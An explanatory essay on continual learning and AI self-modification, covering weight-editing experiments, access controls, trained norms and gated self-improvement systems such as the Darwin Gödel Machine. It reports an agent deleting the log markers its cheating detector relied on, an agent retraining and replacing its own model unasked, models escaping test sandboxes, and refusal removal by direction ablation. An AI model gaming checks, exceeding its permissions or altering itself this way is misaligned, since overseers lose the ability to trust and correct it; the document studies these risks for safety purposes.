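Continual problems would be common if the "big world hypothesis" of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton is right. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. It has to use an approximation that suits its present situation and replace it when the situation changes. Similarly, a hiker with room for only one map sheet has to keep changing sheets, even if the landscape stays the same. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes the agent's task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information,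 and criticises existing test environments for changing in unnatural ways.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, prove a version of the hypothesis. Their agent is a program that runs inside its own environment, much as a pattern of cells can carry out a computation inside Conway's Game of Life. The environment is therefore always bigger than the agent, however large the agent grows. The agent tries to maximise a quantity they call interactivity:

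I = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that would produce the agent's future behaviour. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that would produce it given the agent's past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the practical version takes the prediction error of a predictor frozen at the present moment and subtracts the error of one that keeps learning.

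By the theorem, an agent pursuing this goal is suboptimal if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from how the goal is defined, because a predictor that stops changing has the same error as its frozen copy, so the difference is zero. Nobody would judge a system that reads X-rays by this measure. The theorem shows that some goals require learning never to stop, however large the agent is, but it doesn't show how many useful tasks are like that.

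The same paper also found that continuing to learn is difficult. In its experiment, a standard deep network couldn't sustain interactivity, while a simpler network built only from linear layers could. The usual networks may therefore struggle to keep learning, even where the theory favours an agent that never stops.

### Longer contexts, retrieval and retraining

People who think frozen models are good enough point to what these models have already achieved. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even if they stayed near their current level and never learned continually. Transformer's article reports both views and the opposing one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning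 a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees. The two sides disagree partly about what to aim for. A system can be very useful without doing everything a human employee does, and designers don't have to reproduce every human ability.

One writer on the safety forums used to argue often that in-context learning wouldn't be enough without weight updates. The writer still thinks so, but admits that this view has made their predictions worse, and now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough.

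New facts are the easiest case for a frozen model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database or the web and adds what it finds to the context, so the model can report yesterday's election result. Researchers at Georgia Tech compared such methods with changing the weights. They invented elections, disasters and sporting events set between 2030 and 2035, so no model could have seen the answers. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, their method, Synapse, has another language model write news articles and questions about these events, then trains the model on them. Accuracy reached 79.07% for Google's Gemma 3, compared with 53.73% for an alternative method, and the advantage was largest on questions that linked several events. But the retrained models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for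 those. The researchers favour combining the two approaches. They haven't yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

Changing the weights from time to time also takes less computation than it used to. Transformer describes an update as retraining the model on everything it already learned plus the new material. A survey by Hou and colleagues describes a less demanding method from Ibrahim and colleagues, who raised the learning rate again and mixed a small amount of the old text into the new. Models of 405 million and 10 billion weights absorbed the new text with almost no loss on the old. In another study in the survey, repeated fine-tuning weakened reasoning and reading comprehension, and the damage increased with size among models of 1 to 7 billion weights, though a third study found that some of the apparent forgetting was recoverable. Periodic retraining can work, but a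 developer has to check after each round what the model has lost.

Whether periodic retraining is enough depends largely on how quickly the world changes compared with how long a new version takes to arrive. Suppose the world changes every T days, each change makes the current model useless, and a new version takes D days. If D is smaller than T, the model is useless for a fraction D/T of the time. If tax rules change once a year and retraining takes 30 days, that is about 8% of the time. If conditions change daily, a model that takes 30 days to retrain is always out of date. This estimate is too pessimistic in most cases, because an outdated model can usually still do most of its tasks and retrieval can supply new facts in the meantime. But it explains why a yearly release may be fine for a legal assistant and far too slow for a model that sets prices.

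### Continual learning in late 2026

The leading language models are fairly slow by this measure. In *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) observe that most providers train on fixed data and release new models every few months. They call the general practice "train-then-fix", meaning that systems are retrained only once their performance has declined. Cursor's frequent releases are an exception.

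Continual learning has gone further in narrower products. In June 2026, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a feature from MVTec Software that uses it to let factory image-recognition systems adapt when production changes.

Expectations for general models were higher. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning would be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Research advanced, but in August 2026 Hou and colleagues were still listing open challenges for agents that keep improving. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable"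 and say they are aiming for a model with a trillion weights. These are the founders' hopes, published on an investor's website, rather than results.

Several research systems now change some weights during use and leave others alone. Google's Titans runs a small memory module beside a larger model that stays frozen. The module updates its own weights when something surprising happens. Sakana's Doc-to-LoRA, released in February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document into LoRA weights without a training run. The Rio Times notes that in the November preprint about a model that edited its own weights, every session began from the original weights, so the improvements never accumulated.

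A developer of a system like Titans could truthfully say that the main model is frozen even though the product learns from its users. The statement "the weights are frozen" is informative only if it covers every set of weights that affects the output, including adapters and memory modules.

### Where stopping is costly

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent should keep learning if it can't find or represent the best policy with the resources it has, and if it still receives a reward signal that measures its performance. The first condition fails for checkers, since a program that has provably solved the game can't improve its results by learning more. Many systems did well with frozen policies, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and programs that steered stratospheric balloons. In these cases the environment stayed the same, was easy to simulate, or had little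 time to change during a short deployment.

The ride-hailing company Lyft had a harder problem, because each time its software assigns a driver to a passenger, that driver moves, which changes the best assignments for everyone else. Demand also changes with the season and during large concerts. In 2021, Lyft began using a reinforcement learning algorithm that updated itself from the results of its own matches. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft's engineers admitted that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust, so they tested theirs extensively before releasing it worldwide.

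Cursor Tab, a code-completion model, handles over 400 million requests a day, including for code unlike anything in its training data. With frequent updates based on users' reactions, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Behdin and colleagues present this as a benefit of never-ending learning. But the figures don't include a comparison with a model trained once on the same reactions and then frozen, so some of the gain may come from better training data rather than from continued learning.

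The evidence from manufacturing has a similar gap. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance, using five years of data from 25 product configurations. New configurations kept arriving while old ones stayed in production, and such factories often produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Most of those alternatives also learned from new data, for example by ordinary fine-tuning, so the 40% mainly reflects the cost of learning badly, and not learning at all could cost more.

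"Mandatory" therefore means that a system is worse off without learning, and how much worse depends on the task. Freezing the weights is a serious handicap in work like Lyft's or Bosch's, where conditions change faster than engineers can retrain and feedback keeps arriving. It may also be a serious handicap in research that builds new concepts on top of one another, though this rests on Byrnes's untested prediction. It matters little for a solved game, and for many office tasks a frozen model can manage with documents, notes and an occasional new version. The commenter's word "mandatory" best describes in-context learning, because a language model couldn't follow instructions at all without it.

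## Can deeper self-modification be switched off?

To turn off self-modification, a developer has to name the components that the system may not change, such as its weights, its harness and the tests for its updates. The system may then leave a component alone because it lacks the skill to make a useful change, because it lacks write access, or because it follows a norm against the change that it learned from training or instructions.

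Of these, only access works much like a switch. Developers set it when they install a system and can check it by looking up which accounts may write to which files. They can train a norm into a model, but they have to judge from the model's behaviour whether the training worked. Nobody sets the level of skill, which tends to rise as developers make models better at other work. For a long time, though, lack of skill was the main protection, at least for weights, because a language model with full permission to edit a neural network by hand would only have broken it.

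### Astra's edit of a small model

That changed in public on 2 November 2026, when Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had asked GPT-6 Astra to repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with about 800 million weights. According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the small model often responded to maths problems by repeating the same text until it ran out of room, and 85 of its first 96 test answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

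The researchers gave Astra a Python workspace in which it could read and change the small model's weights, a supply of practice problems, and at most 50 rounds of running the model. They did not allow gradient descent. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and each layer adds something to the list. Astra traced the repetition to a particular pattern across those numbers, called a direction, that the 15th and 19th layers were adding. It weakened what the two layers added along that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

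The model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The share of maths answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, which explains most of the improvement. The small model could already do much of the maths, but it had rarely finished an answer.

Takehi and colleagues tested this explanation on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which is also weak at maths but seldom repeats itself. Astra's best edit raised Gemma's MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. They concluded that editing weights can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but can't necessarily give it a new one.

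Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking the MIT work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they relay a critic's finding that the maths gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, and they note that the MIT researchers ran most of their conditions only once. The 48.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much such edits usually achieve, though a smaller gain would still show that Astra could find and weaken the cause of a fault.

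The London team had more success with another of the MIT experiments. In it, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without any tools. The MIT network scored 517, and three new attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out the possibility that Astra was recalling a memorized network, the team asked for networks for a mirrored Breakout and an upside-down one, which exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515, while Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version.

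Goworek and colleagues then found that Astra had in effect designed a program, which tracks the ball and moves the paddle under it, and written it out as the weights of its Breakout network. The network has only 815 nonzero weights, which act as on/off switches. Two models independently translated it back into short Python programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. No such simple program exists for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy on that task. Comparing each image with an average picture of each digit gets 82%, and ordinary training gets 97%.

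### How far the skill goes

Other researchers doubt that Astra understood the small language model it repaired. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find an edit that raises a score through search, by trying changes until one works. Whether the editor understood the network matters to scientists who hope AI systems will explain neural networks to them. It matters much less to a developer who wants the weights to stay as they are, because an edit found by trial and error changes the system just as much as one based on insight.

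*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets 42 tasks that limit how often an agent may run the network it is editing. The limit is meant to separate search from analysis. Agents are scored from 0 to 1 on how much they improve the network, with deductions for damage to its other abilities. A 10% drop in those abilities lowers the score by 20%. On writing small networks from scratch, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.829 and GPT-6.1-sol 0.863. On repairing faulty ones, they scored 0.404 and 0.571, although GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. When the faulty network was a language model, no agent came close to matching a repair made by gradient descent.

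Agents were also bad at recognizing when an edit was impossible. Some tasks required knowledge the network had never learned, and agents had to distinguish these from tasks that were merely hard. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. An agent with this weakness could keep modifying its own weights in pursuit of an improvement it can't achieve.

These limits are less reassuring to a developer because they haven't been stable. Goworek and colleagues gave the same games to older models and found that the ability to write weights had appeared in steps between late 2025 and September 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly couldn't write a good game-playing program even in Python. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Two months later, Astra's networks scored half to two-thirds as much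 as its programs.

The London team suspects that the ability came from further training of existing models, perhaps on coding tasks, rather than from new base models. Its indirect evidence is that Astra and two earlier OpenAI models split text into tokens identically, which suggests that OpenAI kept the same base. Hindustan Times quotes Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, who thinks instead that the skill emerged only because the model had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Either way, nobody seems to have set out to build it. A developer who relied on models lacking this skill would have lost that protection between two releases and learned of the loss from a blog post by outsiders.

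### A model that edits itself

Astra worked on models thousands of times smaller than itself, so its edits were not self-modification. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, preprint, 16 November 2026), the source of the earlier example of a direct edit, describes a model editing its own weights. The model was Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of the one Astra repaired. During a session, it edits a copy of its weights, which it can run on test problems, while the weights doing the reasoning stay fixed.

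One session shows the method. The model first received a report on its own failures: 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, found that they differed most in a late layer, and edited there. Tests showed that this made things worse. It then moved to layer 8, took the average difference u between 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and changed the two matrices W through which that layer writes:

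W′ = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

The vector u has length 1, and uuᵀW gives the part of the layer's output that lies along u, so the edit removes 5% of that part and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the hidden state had two numbers and u pointed along the first, an output of (3, 4) would become (2.85, 4). On 490 problems not used in any session, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which is barely statistically significant by the usual test.

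The larger gains came after the researchers added a check. Their software tested each edit once on problems the model couldn't access, and the model then either submitted or withdrew the edit. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times. The best edit brought accuracy to 63.8% by raising one setting, a bias, by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times on one problem.

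The model corrected much the same fault in itself that Astra had corrected in a small related model. Neither study shows a model giving itself new knowledge or a new goal.

Fan and colleagues also asked the model to repair a copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong random noise, after which the copy solved nothing, and told the original model only that some values were corrupted. The original found a weight 1,397 times larger than was typical for its matrix, then capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the model located the fault correctly but lost much of the benefit by also capping values in undamaged matrices.

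Smaller models of the same family did far worse. The version with 2 billion weights could hardly write working code and made no edit. The 4-billion version added random noise to its weights, which reduced its score on its own tests to zero, and withdrew the changes only at the end. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0.0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but their evidence is weak because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. The 27-billion model also withdrew its edit under the same token limit as the others. It succeeded only in sessions with a lower limit, which left time for more tests.

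Even with these weaknesses, the study shows that developers cannot rely on a system lacking the skill to modify itself. A freely available model of moderate size made a useful change to its own weights in a few hours on one graphics processor. Editing weights by hand is about the hardest way for a system to modify itself. Rewriting a harness or starting a training run with standard tools takes ordinary programming, which commercial coding agents are built to do well.

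### Keeping weights and code out of reach

When anything restrained the model in these sessions, it was a limit on access. The researchers gave it the weights but blocked gradients, optimisers, network access and edits to certain layers. Deployed systems usually have no access to their weights at all. When a programmer uses a commercial coding agent, the model runs on the provider's servers and sends back text, and software on the programmer's machine carries out the commands in that text. The agent may be able to delete every file on that machine, but the weights aren't stored there.

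If the weights are on the machine where the agent runs commands, the operating system can protect them. Every program runs under an account, and the system records which accounts may read or write each file. A developer can put the weights and the harness under one account and run the agent's commands under another that may only read them. In-context learning still works, because it doesn't change the weights. The developer can also give the agent a folder where it can write notes.

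Signed releases guard against changes that get past the permissions. The developer runs the finished weights through a hash function, which produces a short string that will almost certainly differ if even one weight changes. The developer then signs the string with a secret key. Before a server loads the weights, it recomputes the string and checks the signature with the matching public key. An agent that had altered the file would need the secret key to make the server accept it. The check covers the file only at the moment of loading, not the copy in the server's working memory. An agent that could edit the checking program could also remove the check, so both the program and the secret key need protection.

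Real systems need updates, so the developer has to keep the ability to change the weights. The safest place for it is a process outside the agent, with its own accounts and keys, that trains or builds a new version, tests it, signs it and releases it. The agent can suggest a change but can't put it into effect. Cursor's pipeline for Composer works this way.

Two of the November studies show how easily such arrangements can be incomplete. In the repair task, Fan and colleagues wanted the model to work without seeing its undamaged weights, so the tools they gave it returned only the damaged copy. But they hadn't blocked access to the disk, where the undamaged weights were also stored. When they checked the model's code afterwards, they found that it had never opened those files, although it could have.

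Marasini and colleagues were stricter. They cut their agents off from the rest of the machine, removed the software for running models, and allowed only two connections, one to the agent's own model and one to an interface that provides weights. Even so, they couldn't directly forbid an agent to run the network it was studying. Running a network is arithmetic on its weights, so an agent that may read the weights and do arithmetic can run it. A cap on computation wouldn't help, because some permitted analyses use more computation than a run. They had to trace each operation on the weights and look for sequences that amounted to a run.

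Their audit checked for 28 warning signs, including attempts to run gradient descent or escape the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agents worked. It flagged 39 of 312 runs, or one in eight. File permissions alone would not have produced a record of these runs to review. Nobody had reviewed them when the paper appeared, so some may be false alarms.

### The objection from computer security

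The main argument against the switch comes from a participant in the LessWrong thread *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, who objects that self-modification is just a special case of running arbitrary code. The participant says a system could rent a computer over the internet and run a changed version of itself there, or exploit a security flaw where it already runs. Security researchers discover new flaws every year, and this is unlikely to stop.

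The objection is stronger for a coding agent than it was when the participant wrote it. An intruder has to find a flaw before a computer will run the intruder's code, but people deliberately give coding agents a command line. The agent then needs a flaw only to get from the permitted area to the protected one. Agents have found such flaws too. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have escaped testing environments and got into the networks of other organisations.

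The objection shows that nobody can guarantee the switch. How much this matters depends on how often an agent gets past the protection and how often it has the chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one task in a million ends with an agent writing to something it shouldn't, and that a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such write on a given day is

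1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

A failure rate that would be excellent for a single machine still gives the company a breach on most days, so the company would have to plan to find and undo unauthorised changes as well as prevent them.

But an agent that can run arbitrary code can't necessarily change a particular protected file. Even with full control of a programmer's laptop, it can't write to weights on the provider's servers unless it also breaks into those servers, which would require finding a second flaw. If it does alter the weights, they no longer match their signature, so the developer can detect the change and restore the released version.

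Renting a computer doesn't remove these barriers either. The agent can't run a changed copy of itself without its weights, which a provider like OpenAI or Anthropic keeps secret. An open model's weights are free to download, so the only barrier is the cost of the hardware. In both cases the original system stays as it was, and the changed copy is closer to a successor. Whether a switch on one system restrains what it builds is a separate question.

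The objection also applies to learning, since a system that could run any code on its own server could restart the training program that its developer had left idle. Yet developers freeze models and sell them as frozen, and customers reasonably rely on that. If developers can switch off weight updates despite imperfect security, they can switch off self-modification to the same standard. The commenter's "probably" was about right for that standard, though it would be too weak for a system whose escape could do irreversible harm.

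### Telling the model not to

Norms matter most where a developer can't withdraw access without making the agent useless. For example, an agent that maintains training code has to be able to edit it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not shape the training, values or instructions of any AI model, including itself, in ways that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. Its principals are the parties whose instructions it acts on, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. The words "would forbid" extend the rule to cases that nobody thought of in advance. Claude should also not undermine its principals' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. It may help train models, even its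 own successors, when the people responsible want it to, so the constitution does not ban self-modification in general.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model not to pursue goals of its own as ends in themselves, such as self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, or collecting computing power, data or credentials. A model that followed this instruction would not modify itself to serve such goals. It might still modify itself as a step in someone else's task, where the more general instructions to stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects apply.

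TechRadar reported that in a September 2026 test by the security company Irregular, an agent asked to repair an application retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to. An agent can therefore carry out deeper self-modification without aiming to change itself, simply by treating its own model as part of the software it has to fix.

A model also needs competence to follow a norm. Fan and colleagues told every model to leave its weights alone unless an edit clearly helped without lowering accuracy. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly complied, as its withdrawals show. The 9-billion-parameter model broke the rule by submitting the edit that ruined it. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. A more strongly worded rule would not have helped, because the model was bad at testing.

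Trained norms have a further weakness that applies only to self-modification. They are stored in the model's weights, so a system that can edit its weights can also damage the norm against editing them, perhaps by accident. Several of the edits that Fan and colleagues describe use direction ablation. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this technique to show that refusal in a range of chat models depended on a single direction, and that removing it made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Fan and colleagues measured whether their edited model solved maths problems, but they report no test of whether it still refused the requests it had refused before.

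That makes norms a poor last line of defence for weights. They work better as a reason for an agent not to attack the permissions that protect its weights. A written instruction in the harness has a similar weakness, because an agent that can edit the harness can delete the instruction.

### What a developer gives up

The claim holds only if developers can turn self-modification off and lose little by doing so. On the evidence of November 2026, they would lose very little by giving up direct weight editing. Its best results came from stopping answers that wouldn't end, and a developer with a training pipeline has other ways to fix that. Turing told his audience in 1947 that a machine might alter its own instructions, and added, according to The Rio Times, that "this of course does not get us very far."

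Fan and colleagues expect self-editing to get further because it is convenient. A self-edit needs no training pipeline and adds no computation to later answers, and anyone who can tell a model what is going wrong could ask for one. They imagine robots that collect their mistakes while working and rewrite themselves between tasks. If that worked reliably, users without a training pipeline would have a strong reason to grant the access that developers now withhold. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

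Ruling out changes to the harness is a greater limitation. Much of what an agent does, such as the order of its steps or the way it recovers from an error, is fixed in code, and the agent can't repair faults in that code by taking notes. A developer can have people make the repairs, at human speed, or can let the agent change part of the system and keep the rest fixed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) takes the second approach. It freezes the base model and lets the agent modify only a small adapter that steers the model and a harness that keeps a record of every version. Each change must pass a gate.

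## Can self-modification be allowed but gated?

A developer can gate changes to a component, allowing only those that pass a test, as Cursor does with its release tests for Composer. Gates can govern deeper self-modification as well as learning. A gate's value depends on its test, which could be so strict that it blocks every change or so loose that it blocks none. A human reviewer can be the gate, but most research is about automatic gates, which rely on proofs, benchmark scores or statistical tests.

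### Proof before change

The strictest gate comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. His machine lives for T time steps and runs a program p with two parts. One part deals with the environment, and could be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. At time t, the machine tries to maximise the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

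Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and r is the reward at each step. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the cost of each action, whatever the designers know about the environment, and p itself. It then looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

u(switch to the replacement now) > u(keep running p)

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite any part of p, including the proof searcher.

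The right-hand side covers everything p might do later, including finding a better replacement. Adopting a replacement that passes is therefore better than waiting for any alternative p would have found. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the original search method. The proof doesn't need exact values for the two utilities. If a change makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring.

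The machine can change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. This keeps its goal stable, but it also preserves any mistakes in it. If the designers reward a cleaning robot for the amount of dust it collects, a new goal of keeping the floor clean will probably look worse by the old measure, and the robot will reject it. The gate is less stable than the goal. Schmidhuber points out that the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time if the best strategy in its environment is to repeat one simple action forever.

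No practical AI system works this way, partly because of a limit on what can be proved. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber isn't very worried by this, since people can't prove those improvements either. Writing the axioms is a more serious difficulty. Engineers can describe a processor's behaviour exactly, but a coding agent's environment also includes programmers, their projects, and a language model whose behaviour nobody can derive from its weights.

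Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool seems useful, but a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, and nobody can prove in advance whether it will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine was not feasible until capable language-model agents appeared, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then used experiments instead of requiring proof that a change would help.

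### Benchmark scores instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains one simple agent with a command line and a file editor. It then repeats the following steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a feature that might have helped.
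3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The software tests the child on ten tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and takes more tests.

The language model inside the agents stays frozen, so only the harness changes. In one run, the agents learned to replace specific text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

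After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. Its scores improved early and then levelled off, which suggests the modified agents had become better at modifying code.

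The 50.0% score on SWE-bench is probably somewhat too high, because the software chose the best agent by its score on the same tasks. As a check, the researchers tested each run's best agent on the other benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the best agent from the Polyglot run scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20.0%. The SWE-bench gain also carried over when the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one.

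A good harness is therefore valuable, but an agent doesn't have to build its own. The best agent the run produced for SWE-bench did about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. The run took about two weeks and a lot of paid computation. A developer with skilled engineers could have switched off self-modification here and lost little, though that would change if self-modifying agents became faster and cheaper than engineers.

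The archive's entry requirement is deliberately loose. An agent can join with a lower score than its parent, and the score affects only its chance of having children. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two such drops, at rounds 4 and 56. A gate that accepted only improvements would have ended that line at the first drop. A developer could use a loose gate for the archive, where agents run only in a sealed test environment, and a strict one for agents that users will rely on.

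Zhang and colleagues warn that a change that raises an agent's benchmark score may also introduce a security flaw or unwanted behaviour that the benchmark doesn't measure, and that later generations may make the problem worse. They add that the agents' code may become too complicated for people to understand. The researchers ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit, watched the changes, and kept a full record of each agent's ancestors. They found no sign of malicious behaviour, but one agent defeated a test.

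The test came from a separate experiment on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. The researchers then ran the system for 150 rounds, rewarding agents that avoided the fault.

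One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by filtering out some of the imaginary calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it. The agent could still cheat because the detector relied on a log that the agent's own code produced, so a gate needs to protect its evidence as well as its test.

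The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't let agents change its most important controls, which are how the archive works and how the software picks parents. Zhang and colleagues left these fixed to save computation and suggest letting agents modify them in future. Other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. This can leave much less time for a gate to test a change before the agent uses it.

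### A limit on what the system can become

A benchmark gate can also fail without cheating, because a system that tries enough changes may find some that help only on the test tasks. Wang and colleagues prove under what conditions this risk rules out any general guarantee that the system will do well on new cases.

Their theorem is about the reachable family, the set of functions the system could end up using after any series of changes its own decision rule would make. They measure the family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For polynomials of degree d, as in the earlier example, the VC dimension is d + 1.

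A family is learnable, in the sense the theorem uses, if a learner can get close to the best function in it from a limited number of examples. More precisely, for any small error ε and any small probability δ, there must be some number of examples that is enough to come within ε of the best function with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number has to work wherever the examples come from. The theorem states that the reachable family is learnable if and only if

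VC(reachable family) ≤ K for some finite K

If K is finite, the gap between a function's error on m examples and its true error is at most about √((K + log(1/δ))/m), for every function in the family at once. This bound shrinks as m grows, so low error on enough examples is evidence of low error in general. If the capacity is unlimited, the family can match any pattern of answers on some set of points larger than the learner's set of examples, however many examples it has, so no number of examples is enough in every case.

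The limit has to apply to the whole reachable family, not just to each version of the system. A set containing a single function has a VC dimension of zero, because it gives only one answer at each point. But a system that could move among all such sets could reach every function, so the combined family would have unlimited capacity.

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two conditions, which they call Two-Gate. The first uses a validation set, which is a set of examples that the learner didn't train on:

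validation error of new version ≤ validation error of old version − (2ε_V + τ)

Here ε_V is the largest likely gap between a version's validation error and its true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement the developer wants to accept. The second condition is that every function available to the new version belongs to a family of capacity at most K that the developer fixed in advance.

Suppose the old version has a validation error of 20%, ε_V is 2 percentage points, and τ is 1 point. The new version must have a validation error of 15% or less. In the worst case, the old version's true error is 18% and the new version's is 17%, which is still an improvement of 1 point. The rule also limits how many changes the system can make. If the true error starts at 20% and the best function in the family has an error of 5%, the gate can accept at most 15 changes, because each one must lower the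 true error by at least 1 point.

This protection requires a lot of data. If we ignore a constant, ε_V is about √((K + log(1/δ))/n) for n validation examples. If the capacity K is only 10 and δ is 5%, reducing ε_V to 2 percentage points takes about 32,500 examples. The SWE-bench run tested most of its working agents on 60 tasks. With 60 examples, ε_V would be about 47 points and the gate would reject almost everything. This comparison is rough, since nobody knows the capacity of an agent's harness. Wang and colleagues say that finding usable measures of capacity for systems with many changing parts is an open problem.

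The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from a source that doesn't change, which isn't true if an agent's users change their habits or its own actions affect what it sees next. The validation set must be separate from the training set, and the error on each example must be bounded. The developer has to choose the capacity limit and the thresholds before looking at the validation results. The paper analyses one kind of change at a time, so a system that changes several parts at once needs a single limit on everything the changes could produce together.

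A system that breaks these conditions loses the guarantee, but it won't necessarily fail. Large neural networks often do well on new data even though their capacity is far too high for this kind of guarantee. Wang and colleagues accept this, and argue only that developers can't count on good results on new data in general if a system keeps enlarging the set of functions it can choose from.

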